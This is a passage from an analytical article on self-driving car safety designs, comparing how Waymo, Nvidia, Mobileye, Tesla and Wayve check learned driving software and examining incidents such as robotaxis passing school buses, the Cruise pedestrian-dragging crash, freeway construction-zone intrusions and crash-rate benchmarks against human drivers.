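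In its safety report, Nvidia recommends combining generative AI with guardrails and good estimates of the AI's uncertainty. An evaluator that chose based only on uncertainty would miss cases in which a network is confident but wrong. Testing the trajectory itself would catch some of these cases.

Nvidia says the guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, lane departure warnings, blind spot monitoring and collision warnings. Software called a hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that faults elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls, and a scheduler gives programs predictable timing. The hypervisor and scheduler address two of the conditions for Sha's Simplex design, isolation and timing. But a rule for emergency braking may still need a trained detector to find the pedestrian. Most of the listed functions also only give warnings,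 which are useful only when a person is driving.

In the CLA, somebody is. Nvidia describes these functions as part of an enhanced Level 2 system:

- driving from one address to another through city traffic, including turns and lane selection
- proactive collision avoidance
- automated parking in tight spaces
- steering that the driver and the system share

Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius also called the system Level 2 after driving with it for more than an hour in heavy traffic. The driver is the last fallback, regardless of the evaluator's output.

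Huang said that the CLA would be on the road in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia announced that it expected the US launch by the end of the year. The two dates may refer to different markets. It is also uncertain whether the CLA uses Alpamayo, the model whose explanations often failed to match its driving. Huang described Alpamayo as part of the full system, but Nvidia released Alpamayo 1 for researchers and does not mention it when describing the CLA's software.

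The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Nvidia attributes this partly to the car's active safety features, so the rating is some evidence that functions such as emergency braking work, but it is little evidence of how well the end-to-end stack drives through a city.

### Mobileye

Mobileye makes the most use of redundancy. It builds one description of the road from cameras and another from radar and lidar. It tested each in a separate fleet of cars, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that the usual practice of merging all the sensor data into one description only lets the sensors complement each other, because the car still depends on that single description.

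The reasoning goes back to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced RSS. Its authors calculated that engineers would need more than a billion hours of driving to validate a perception system directly, which is a year's driving for 3.3 million cars. They proposed that the car follow the majority of three subsystems, which goes wrong only if at least two fail together. If each fails with probability *p* in an hour and the failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most:

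3 × *p*²

To get this down to one in a billion, each subsystem may fail about once every 55,000 hours. Engineers can collect that much driving, so the saving would be enormous. (The paper's formula has an extra factor for subsystems that are only approximately independent.)

The result is very sensitive to shared failures. If, for each pair of subsystems, 1% of one subsystem's failures coincided with a failure of the other, the majority could be wrong as often as once every 1.8 million hours, about 550 times the target rate. Using different sensors should make shared failures rarer, but neither cameras nor lidar can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Mobileye multiplies the two subsystems' probabilities of missing an object, as if their failures were independent.

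A majority vote also works only for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake hard. If one system detects a lane that bends left, another a lane that bends right and a third a straight one, there is no majority. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Shwartz, propose a design with a Primary, a Guardian and a Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each work out where the lane is. The Guardian only judges whether the Primary's answer is valid. If it is, the car follows the Primary; otherwise it follows the Fallback.

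This combination again fails only if at least two of the three parts fail. For example, a wrong answer from the Primary does no harm if the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is right. The probability of failure is therefore calculated as for a majority vote, again assuming that the parts fail independently. The Guardian doesn't check the Fallback's answer, so the Fallback has to be good enough to drive the car. Mobileye describes it as a full self-driving system, which can do much more than make an emergency stop in a straight line.

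Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue against training one network on all the sensors at once. Radar and lidar are easier to learn from than cameras. Once a network gets 999 out of 1,000 cases right using the easier sensors, only the remaining case does much to train it to use the camera, so learning could take about a thousand times longer. They state this as a theorem about an artificial problem with five inputs, each +1 or −1, and real driving may be different. Waymo trains on all its sensors together and reports far better results than with any of them removed, but this does not show that its model learns all it could from the cameras.

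Mobileye uses learned software for perception and increasingly for planning. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* describes how the company trains its planning software in simulations with many road users to learn how others respond to the car's decisions. A slower layer interprets scenes such as a police officer blocking a lane and can make the driving more cautious, much like Waymo's vision-language model.

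Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) says that the RSS driving rules, which include a safe-distance formula, encode principles that "don't need to be learned". Mobileye claims that a car that follows RSS will never cause an accident, but it sets a separate failure target for the perception that RSS relies on.

Of the five designs, this is probably the closest to a learned driver with written safety rules around it. It has had little driverless use so far. TechTime reports that more than 100 Volkswagen ID. Buzz vans with Mobileye's system are in pilot programmes, and that Mobileye plans its own US service of about 100 vehicles in 2027. Shashua does not expect to remove the remote human backup until 2029 or 2030.

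### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla's driving software used to consist of separate modules with explicit code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says the modules were much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Tesla has replaced most of this code with an end-to-end model.

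Wayve, a British start-up, chose end-to-end learning when it began in 2017. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that its single network produces natural, safe and fluent driving. The Cambridge Department of Engineering, where Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall did his doctorate, says the approach uses no detailed maps, hand-coded rules or fixed service areas. Wayve's main selling point is that such a model can adapt to new cities more easily.

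In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall says that a company can't rely on more data alone to eliminate hallucinations. It has to design an architecture that learns end to end and is safe by design. One of Wayve's diagrams includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could not find out what it does. Wayve has also written about giving its models an "innate safety reflex", which sounds more like part of the driving model than a check on it.

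Elluswamy's remarks in this debate don't mention a separate checker at Tesla. The company could have one and not disclose it, so this is weak evidence either way. In customers' cars, the driver is the fallback. The Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, has no human backup on board, and operators supervise it remotely, the Israeli news site ynet reports in *לונדון מחכה להן*. The article also reports that Uber's London service with Wayve started in September 2026 with fewer than 20 cars, each with an operator who can intervene.

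An end-to-end driving system can include a conventional check. A reader's comment under the Understanding AI article gives the example of Comma, which makes add-on Level 2 driver assistance. Its camera-based system learns end to end, and a separate safety processor applies Sha's idea by checking the messages between that system and the car. The reader adds that only this processor needs validation at the hardware level, so the rest of the hardware can be built to ordinary commercial standards.

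### The argument over end-to-end models

Waymo's post of August 2026 criticises "pure" end-to-end systems because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its operating scale. He added that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't refresh the page and try again. The interview contains no test results, so outsiders can't judge how far short these systems fell.

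Tesla and Wayve reply that simple architectures with more data and computing power tend to perform best eventually. This has often happened in AI. Waymo partly agrees. It replaced many small specialised models with a few large ones and warns against relying on brittle human assumptions.

The two sides' designs are more similar than their marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo notes that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network, and that a network trained this way can still have separate parts. Understanding AI argues that Waymo's model without its sensor fusion encoder would be very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to keep parts that engineers can test separately.

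Waymo's complaint about black boxes is a good argument for a checker but a weaker one against end-to-end models, because Tesla could keep its network and add a checker with its own means of detecting obstacles. However, Waymo's explicit outputs make it easier to find out why a system keeps proposing bad trajectories.

Waymo also calls gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit", because human supervisors may mask the situations that the software most needs to learn from. Tesla trains on data from customers' cars, whose drivers are still legally responsible. Tesla's supporters reply that the company will quickly overtake Waymo once its software works everywhere, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Electrek, which is sceptical of Tesla, sees no clear evidence that this is happening.

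### Cameras alone or several sensors

Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's robotaxis as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. The usual argument for this is that people drive with their eyes. Cameras are also cheaper, and Mobileye agrees that the cost of lidar makes systems that use it harder to sell widely.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says cameras alone can only "approximately match" a human driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He wants driverless cars to be much safer than people. A camera-only car that fully matched a competent human driver might still satisfy the UN rules of June 2026, though it would fall short of Dolgov's standard.

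Describing its newest sensors, Waymo (2026) says short-range lidar lets its software attach accurate distances to what the cameras show, which helps around pedestrians and opening car doors. Thirumalai adds that AI can't do much about what the sensors miss.

Both companies overstate what their mileage shows. According to a report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents", and presented this as support for using only cameras. Tesla decides which incidents count as notable. Even if the record is perfect, the formula for failure-free miles shows with 95% confidence only that such incidents happen less than once every 127,000 miles, which is almost no evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

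According to Carscoops (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles without anyone at the wheel by August 2026. Waymo says its data clearly show that cameras aren't enough. But all those miles were driven by cars with several kinds of sensor, so they show that this combination can work but don't test cameras alone. Waymo's comparison of models trained with and without some of the sensors is more relevant, but Axios gives no figures for it.

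The choice of sensors is also separate from the choice of model. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* mentions cameras, radar and lidar among the inputs that Wayve's end-to-end model has to handle. So if Tesla's cars turned out to need lidar, this would not show that end-to-end learning had failed.

Each of these companies profits if others accept its view. Axios notes that Waymo would like regulators to adopt standards that favour its long head start. Tesla's share price depends partly on optimism about its self-driving project, and the cars it has already sold could hardly become robotaxis if regulators required lidar. Investors gave Wayve $1 billion after it promised something radically different from Waymo. Mobileye sells chips and radar for the kind of system it recommends, and Nvidia sells the computers that run both of its stacks.

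### The five designs compared

The table below is based on the companies' own statements. Understanding AI independently compared Waymo, Tesla and Wayve using research papers, talks and interviews, but didn't test the cars. No independent test appears to have measured how often each company's checks catch a dangerous plan. "Not described" means that the company's statements discussed above don't mention a component, though the car may still have it.

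| System | Learned | Written by engineers | Checks the output | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Recognition, prediction and planning; apparently part of the validation layer | Probably at least some of the physical limits and traffic rules | Separate "AI-based" validation layer | The ADS; method not described |
| Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz (CLA) | End-to-end driving stack | Rules in the classical safety stack | Safety stack and evaluator | Safety stack; the driver as last resort |
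| Mobileye | Perception and much of the planning | RSS and the rule for switching systems | Guardian and RSS | A second self-driving system |
| Tesla | End-to-end model | Not described | Not described | The driver in customers' cars; not described for the Cybercab, which operators supervise remotely |
| Wayve (London service) | End-to-end model | Not described | "Safety expert sub-system"; function not described | Operator in the car |

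## What a sanity check can miss

Waymo's validation layer is meant to test every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Yet the company's cars have driven past school buses while children were getting on or off, and into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo's recall reports on these incidents don't mention the layer, so it is unclear whether it failed. It may have had no rule for such situations, or it may have had a rule but a wrong description of the road. Outsiders can often establish what a car did, and sometimes why, but they mostly have to infer what a checker did or could have done.

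### Passing a stopped school bus

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove off along its other side. It passed close to students who were getting off, but hit nobody.

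Austin had more cases on record because its school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. By 1 December 2025, Waymo had received 20 citations there since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of six cases, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its ADS has features that keep the car from delaying priority vehicles such as buses. Sometimes, while the car was waiting for a school bus, the software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the road. The features already existed, but this behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend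 to do. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

A purely physical check would probably have accepted many of these plans, because a trajectory past the bus hits nothing and stays on the road if nobody is in the lane beside it. Waymo makes a similar point in its own defence, noting that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars drove past. But the sensors can't detect a child hidden in front of the bus, and a car that hasn't stopped for the bus may not detect the child in time if they step out. If this happens 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed in the earlier examples, the car covers 4.2 metres before the brakes act and hits the child at about 27 km/h.

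An obvious fix is to add the law to the checker, so that it rejects any plan to pass a school bus with active signals. Waymo made a similar change to its driving software, and the updated ADS no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. All the affected cars had the update by 17 November 2025, and Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said it had made them better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

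But a rule about active signals works only if something or someone correctly determines whether the signals are active. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

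The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but its findings establish that the car had stopped and that a human agent then gave it the wrong information. A checker that relied on the agent's answer would have accepted the plan, while one that recognised the stop arm itself might have kept the car stopped. About six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the ADS and its remote staff use to decide whether a car may proceed.

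The violations continued, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

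NHTSA's comparison doesn't show that the update was useless, because the rate of incidents could have fallen even if the total grew. The first incident Waymo linked to the defect happened only eight weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year has passed since the update, although that includes the summer holidays. But the update clearly did not end the problem, and the January case shows at least one way a car could still pass a bus.

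Waymo's reply also has a weakness, because the number of citations depends on who is watching. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman points out that Atlanta's reports depended on people happening to see the cars. He also disputes Peña's comparison with human drivers. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate, he puts Waymo's record around school buses at perhaps ten times worse than theirs. Peña's published remarks include no figures for school buses.

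### Stopping and pulling over

A checker makes a car safer only if the fallback is less dangerous than the plan it replaces. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from a technical investigation that Cruise commissioned.

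| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | She crosses the robotaxi's lane, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, while it speeds up from 9 to 22 km/h |
| 2.9 before | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits her |
| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0.41 before | Cruise's "collision checker" predicts a collision |
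| 0.25 before | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 after | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over, and drags her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 after | It comes to its final stop |

The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to leave the traffic lane to reach a minimal risk condition. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body made a front wheel spin, which triggered a different response. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

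The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so the car apparently worked as designed, but the design could not handle the situation. They did not explain why Cruise wanted its cars to pull over at once. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) plausibly suggests that Cruise was responding to months of criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. Its reconstruction does not mention any test of the pull-over path. A check for obstacles ahead would probably not have rejected that path, because the woman was under the car.

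The crash is also a rare case in which a checker is on record, and the checker seems to have helped. By then the software had mostly lost track of the pedestrian, but it still detected "occupied space" in front of the car and braked for it without identifying it. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, but the car braked too late. According to the investigation, it could have avoided her completely if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Koopman also argues that the car should have slowed down while she was in the crosswalk, as California law requires. Instead it sped up because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

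Koopman's remedy for the dragging is that a car should stay where it is after a crash with a pedestrian until a remote operator has assessed the scene. Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could tell from the video that it had hit someone, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited briefly, it probably would not have dragged the woman.

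In other places, it is dangerous for a vehicle to stay stopped. San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases in 2023 in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responses. They stopped in front of fire stations, drove over hoses and froze at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. The problem has continued since Cruise's service ended. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to a Streetsblog opinion piece.

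A checker that can only reject plans cannot make a stationary car move, and a stationary car passes almost any collision test, even when it is blocking a fire engine. California has given people outside the car part of the job of getting it moving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

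An order to leave should help when a car can drive but hasn't detected that it is in the way. It will help less if the car has frozen because its software can't find an acceptable path, since the order doesn't provide one.

A car should stay still if someone may be underneath it, but should move if it has stopped outside a fire station. The fallback needs a lot of information about the scene to tell these cases apart, which makes it hard to keep simple. A Streetsblog article proposes that companies state in advance what their cars will do in such situations and demonstrate it in a safety test. This would let outsiders examine the choice before an emergency, though it wouldn't make the choice any easier.

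### Driving between the cones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the ADS may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

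Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video footage in which an officer had to swerve in front of the car. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways.

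CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May, and its order shows that it considered that action insufficient. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that Waymo suspended freeway service in other states. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". The statements in these articles don't give a technical cause for the November incidents, and it may differ from the cause of the earlier ones.

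If the ADS fails to recognise a construction zone and the checker relies on the same description of the road, the result is a common-cause failure. It is reasonable to suspect one in Waymo's case, but the recall report doesn't establish this because it doesn't describe what the validation layer received or did.

Giving the checker its own sensor, as is usually advised, might not have been enough here. A separate lidar would detect each cone as a small solid object with a gap wide enough for a car on either side. If the tarmac beyond were empty, an obstacle check would find a clear path. The car would still end up among the construction workers, even though the lidar measured everything correctly, because a row of cones closes a lane by convention rather than by blocking it.

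A map that wrongly shows a closed lane as open can also mislead a checker if the planner uses the same map. The recall report doesn't mention maps, so there is no basis for blaming one for these incidents. In the Cruise crash, however, investigators found that a map error had contributed to the car's decision to move again after it had stopped.

A better remedy is to give the checker information from outside the car. Waymo reported that the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and it has since made operational changes to identify such closures better. A checker with an up-to-date list of closed ramps could reject any route through them without recognising any cones. This check would be simple, easy to verify and fairly independent of the cameras. The list would not cover emergency closures or crews who start early, and no such list would have included the patrol cars on Interstate 280.

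A list also wouldn't resolve a conflict between two hazards. Waymo doesn't describe the "other freeway hazards" its cars were avoiding. If one of them was fast traffic from behind, a checker that forbade entry to the closed lane might have made the car brake in front of that traffic. Slowing down on suspicion, as in Waymo's remedy, is a sensible compromise because a mistaken slowdown does less harm than a mistaken emergency stop.

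### One false alarm per million checks

A checker that tests plans ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million, the average time between needless interventions is:

1,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 28 hours of driving

At one error in a million, which is a very good rate for almost any test, a private driver who uses the car for an hour a day would experience a needless intervention about once a month. A company would see many more across its fleet. The last column of this table assumes 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

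| Safe plans wrongly rejected | One car | Fleet of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Every 2.8 hours | 10,800 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | Every 28 hours | 1,080 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | Every 2,800 hours | 11 a day |

False alarms probably come in bursts, because a misleading reflection on a wet road lasts longer than a tenth of a second, but the table counts each alarm as a separate event. If a burst contains ten alarms on average, a rate of one in a million means one needless intervention every 280 hours instead of every 28. Bursts also make the popular remedy of waiting for a second alarm before braking less effective, because most false alarms would still be there at the next check.

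Crash records offer only indirect evidence about unwarranted braking. Concern about it influenced design most clearly in Tempe, where Uber had suppressed emergency braking for one second because it feared false alarms. Cruise's software took about half a second to command braking after the pedestrian entered the car's lane. Koopman discusses this delay as part of the wider debate over "phantom braking", or braking when nothing is there, and how quickly a car must react to real obstacles. He doesn't claim that Cruise added the delay to prevent false alarms, and the crash doesn't show how often its cars braked needlessly.

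Simulations don't settle the matter either. Mosaic made emergency stops in 0.12% of time steps, and many of them were presumably justified. But for a rate of one false alarm per million checks, only about one in 1,200 of these stops could be unjustified, and the benchmark is far too short to show whether that is the case.

A company could easily measure a checker's false alarm rate by running it in ordinary traffic without connecting it to the brakes, then reviewing every alarm. By the formula for failure-free miles, three million checks without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. That takes 83 hours of driving, or perhaps ten times as long if the alarms come in bursts. Showing that a checker rarely misses a real danger can take millions of hours, because real dangers are rare. Regulators could therefore reasonably ask for a measured false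 alarm rate, even where they have to accept much weaker evidence about misses.

### A rule for every case

After each of these failures, engineers can add a rule to the checker. It could forbid passing a school bus with active signals, entering a closed lane, or moving after hitting a person. Another rule could cover flooded lanes. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for one. With enough such rules, the checker could become as hard to verify as the planner.

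Suppose a sanity check has 20 rules, each of which may or may not apply at a given moment. There are then 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and 190 pairs of rules that might conflict. At ten checks per second, if each rule separately caused one false alarm per million checks, the car would intervene needlessly every 1.4 hours, compared with every 28 hours for a single rule.

The school-bus recall shows that such conflicts occur in practice. Giving way to buses and stopping for school buses are both sensible aims, but a change to the prediction software led the ADS to give way in situations where it should have stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't say whether the features involved were written rules or learned behaviour, but written rules can conflict in the same way.

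Engineers can avoid much of this if every rule in the checker can only forbid something. A plan must then satisfy every rule, and no rule can cancel another. Engineers can verify each rule separately, so 20 rules need roughly 20 proofs instead of a million. With this design, a rule about making way for buses could not have overridden a rule about stopping for them.

A sanity check stops working when its rules forbid every option, including standing still. If a car is waiting for a school bus and a fire engine comes up behind it, one rule forbids it to move and another forbids it to stay. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. A checker with no rule against standing still avoids the conflict, but the car blocks the fire engine.

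Writing a checker's rules may also be easier than recognising when they apply. "Do not pass a school bus with its stop arm out" takes one line of code, but the checker needs to recognise the bus and the arm, which in practice probably requires a trained network. Koopman points out that a stop sign means one thing on a post, another on a school bus and another in the hand of a crossing guard. He would expect an end-to-end model to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, although he doesn't claim that this caused Waymo's violations. A checker that has to distinguish these signs faces much the same difficulty.

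There is a good case for limiting the checker to a few physical dangers and handling some of the others by restricting where and when the car drives. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Software can enforce such a limit with a clock and a map, without having to recognise buses. But the limit would have suspended service for more than eight hours every school day, and Waymo refused. Similarly, California's freeway order will keep Waymo's driverless cars out of freeway construction zones while it lasts, but it also keeps them off freeways where nobody is working.

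## Are driverless vehicles safer than human drivers?

The incidents with school buses, closed lanes and the dragged pedestrian show how driverless cars can fail, but not whether they crash more or less often than people do. The safety argument for removing the driver is about the total number of crashes:

1. Human error contributes to most crashes.
2. An ADS doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone, so it avoids many of these errors.
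3. It adds fewer new errors than it removes.
4. Replacing human drivers with an ADS therefore reduces crashes.

The first premise gets most of the publicity, but the conclusion depends mainly on the third.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

People usually support the first premise by saying that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a short summary of a survey. Investigators went to crash scenes across the United States between 2005 and 2007, and NHTSA used 5,470 of these crashes to represent about 2.2 million. The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to it. They assigned this reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings, such as a slippery road, in another 2%. The reason was unknown in the rest.

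NHTSA warns in the same summary that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. For example, if a driver at the legal speed hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, the investigator might record that the driver wasn't watching the road well enough. A lower speed limit or a ban on parking there might also have prevented the crash, but the survey records only one critical reason per crash.

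Streetsblog (2020) criticises organisations for still citing human error as the cause of crashes. One Maine resident sent NHTSA's summary of its crash survey to the state legislature as an argument against vehicle safety inspections. The survey is poor evidence for that argument, because its investigators mostly looked at the outside of the vehicles and would have missed many mechanical faults.

Even if human error did cause 94% of crashes, this would not show how often software errs. The survey also covers only crashes, so it leaves out every time a driver noticed a danger and avoided it. These occasions must be very common, because human drivers crash rarely for the distance they cover. In four US cities, they had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles, according to Smart Cities Dive, and an ADS would need a lower rate to be safer.

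### What a sober and attentive computer would prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to estimate how much the second premise matters. Its *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) used more than 5,000 case files from the same NHTSA survey and assumed that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, but took the same risks as people.

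Under these assumptions, automation would prevent about a third of crashes. In 23% of crashes, the only errors were in sensing and perceiving, for example because the driver was distracted or couldn't see well. In another 10%, a driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep. The other two-thirds mostly involved misjudging what somebody else would do, driving too fast, following too closely or making the wrong evasive move, which are all mistakes a computer can make without being distracted.

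According to Fudzilla, the industry group Partners for Automated Vehicle Education replied that automation could avoid 72% of the crashes if the estimate also included those due to speeding and breaking traffic laws. The two figures are compatible because IIHS calculated what would happen if automated cars took the same risks as human drivers, while the industry group assumed that they wouldn't. Which figure is closer to reality depends on how companies design their planners.

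Eric Teoh of IIHS said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that, as far as his team knew, Waymo's cars don't speed. Other companies may let their cars do so. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three links to videos, and nobody had reported a crash, so the allegation is still unproven. But a planner that learned from human drivers could easily learn to speed.

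### How researchers build a human benchmark

To test the third premise, researchers need a *human benchmark*, an estimate of how often people would have crashed while driving the same distance in the same places. They can't compare the official records directly, because until 2025 a robotaxi company had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes in which somebody is hurt.

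Waymo describes its own method on its safety data page:

1. Collect the crashes that police recorded in the cities where Waymo operates, and the miles people drove there.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles and the types of road in the comparison. This excludes freeways.
3. Divide the number of vehicles that crashed by the number of miles.
4. For injury crashes, add an estimate of those that nobody reported.
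5. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The correction for unreported crashes uses NHTSA's estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. If police record 2.56 per million miles, the corrected rate is:

2.56 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 3.77 per million miles

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its benchmark for human drivers across all its cities. The benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes, and without that correction the difference would be 74%. The correction comes from national data, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. Its comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use the correction.

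The adjustment for place can matter just as much. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. The average for the city is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the right benchmark is 5:

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5

Human crash rates differ widely between places. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A hypothetical company whose cars had 4 injury crashes per million miles would look safer than human drivers against the San Francisco benchmark and less safe against the Phoenix one.

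### Waymo's crash record

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March. Its data page now covers 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June. The crash counts in the first three rows below are approximations calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Reduction, to March 2026 | Reduction, to June 2026 | Waymo's crashes, to June | Expected of human drivers |
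|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Injured pedestrian | 93% | 93% | 7 | 93 |
| Injured cyclist | 84% | 86% | 9 | 65 |
| Injured motorcyclist | 84% | 82% | 8 | 43 |

These figures include crashes that were entirely somebody else's fault. With only three serious crashes, the long-run average for this distance could be nearly nine. But even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference if the benchmark is roughly right.

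The improvement varies with the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, of which there were 88, compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. An ADS can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the car behind hits it.

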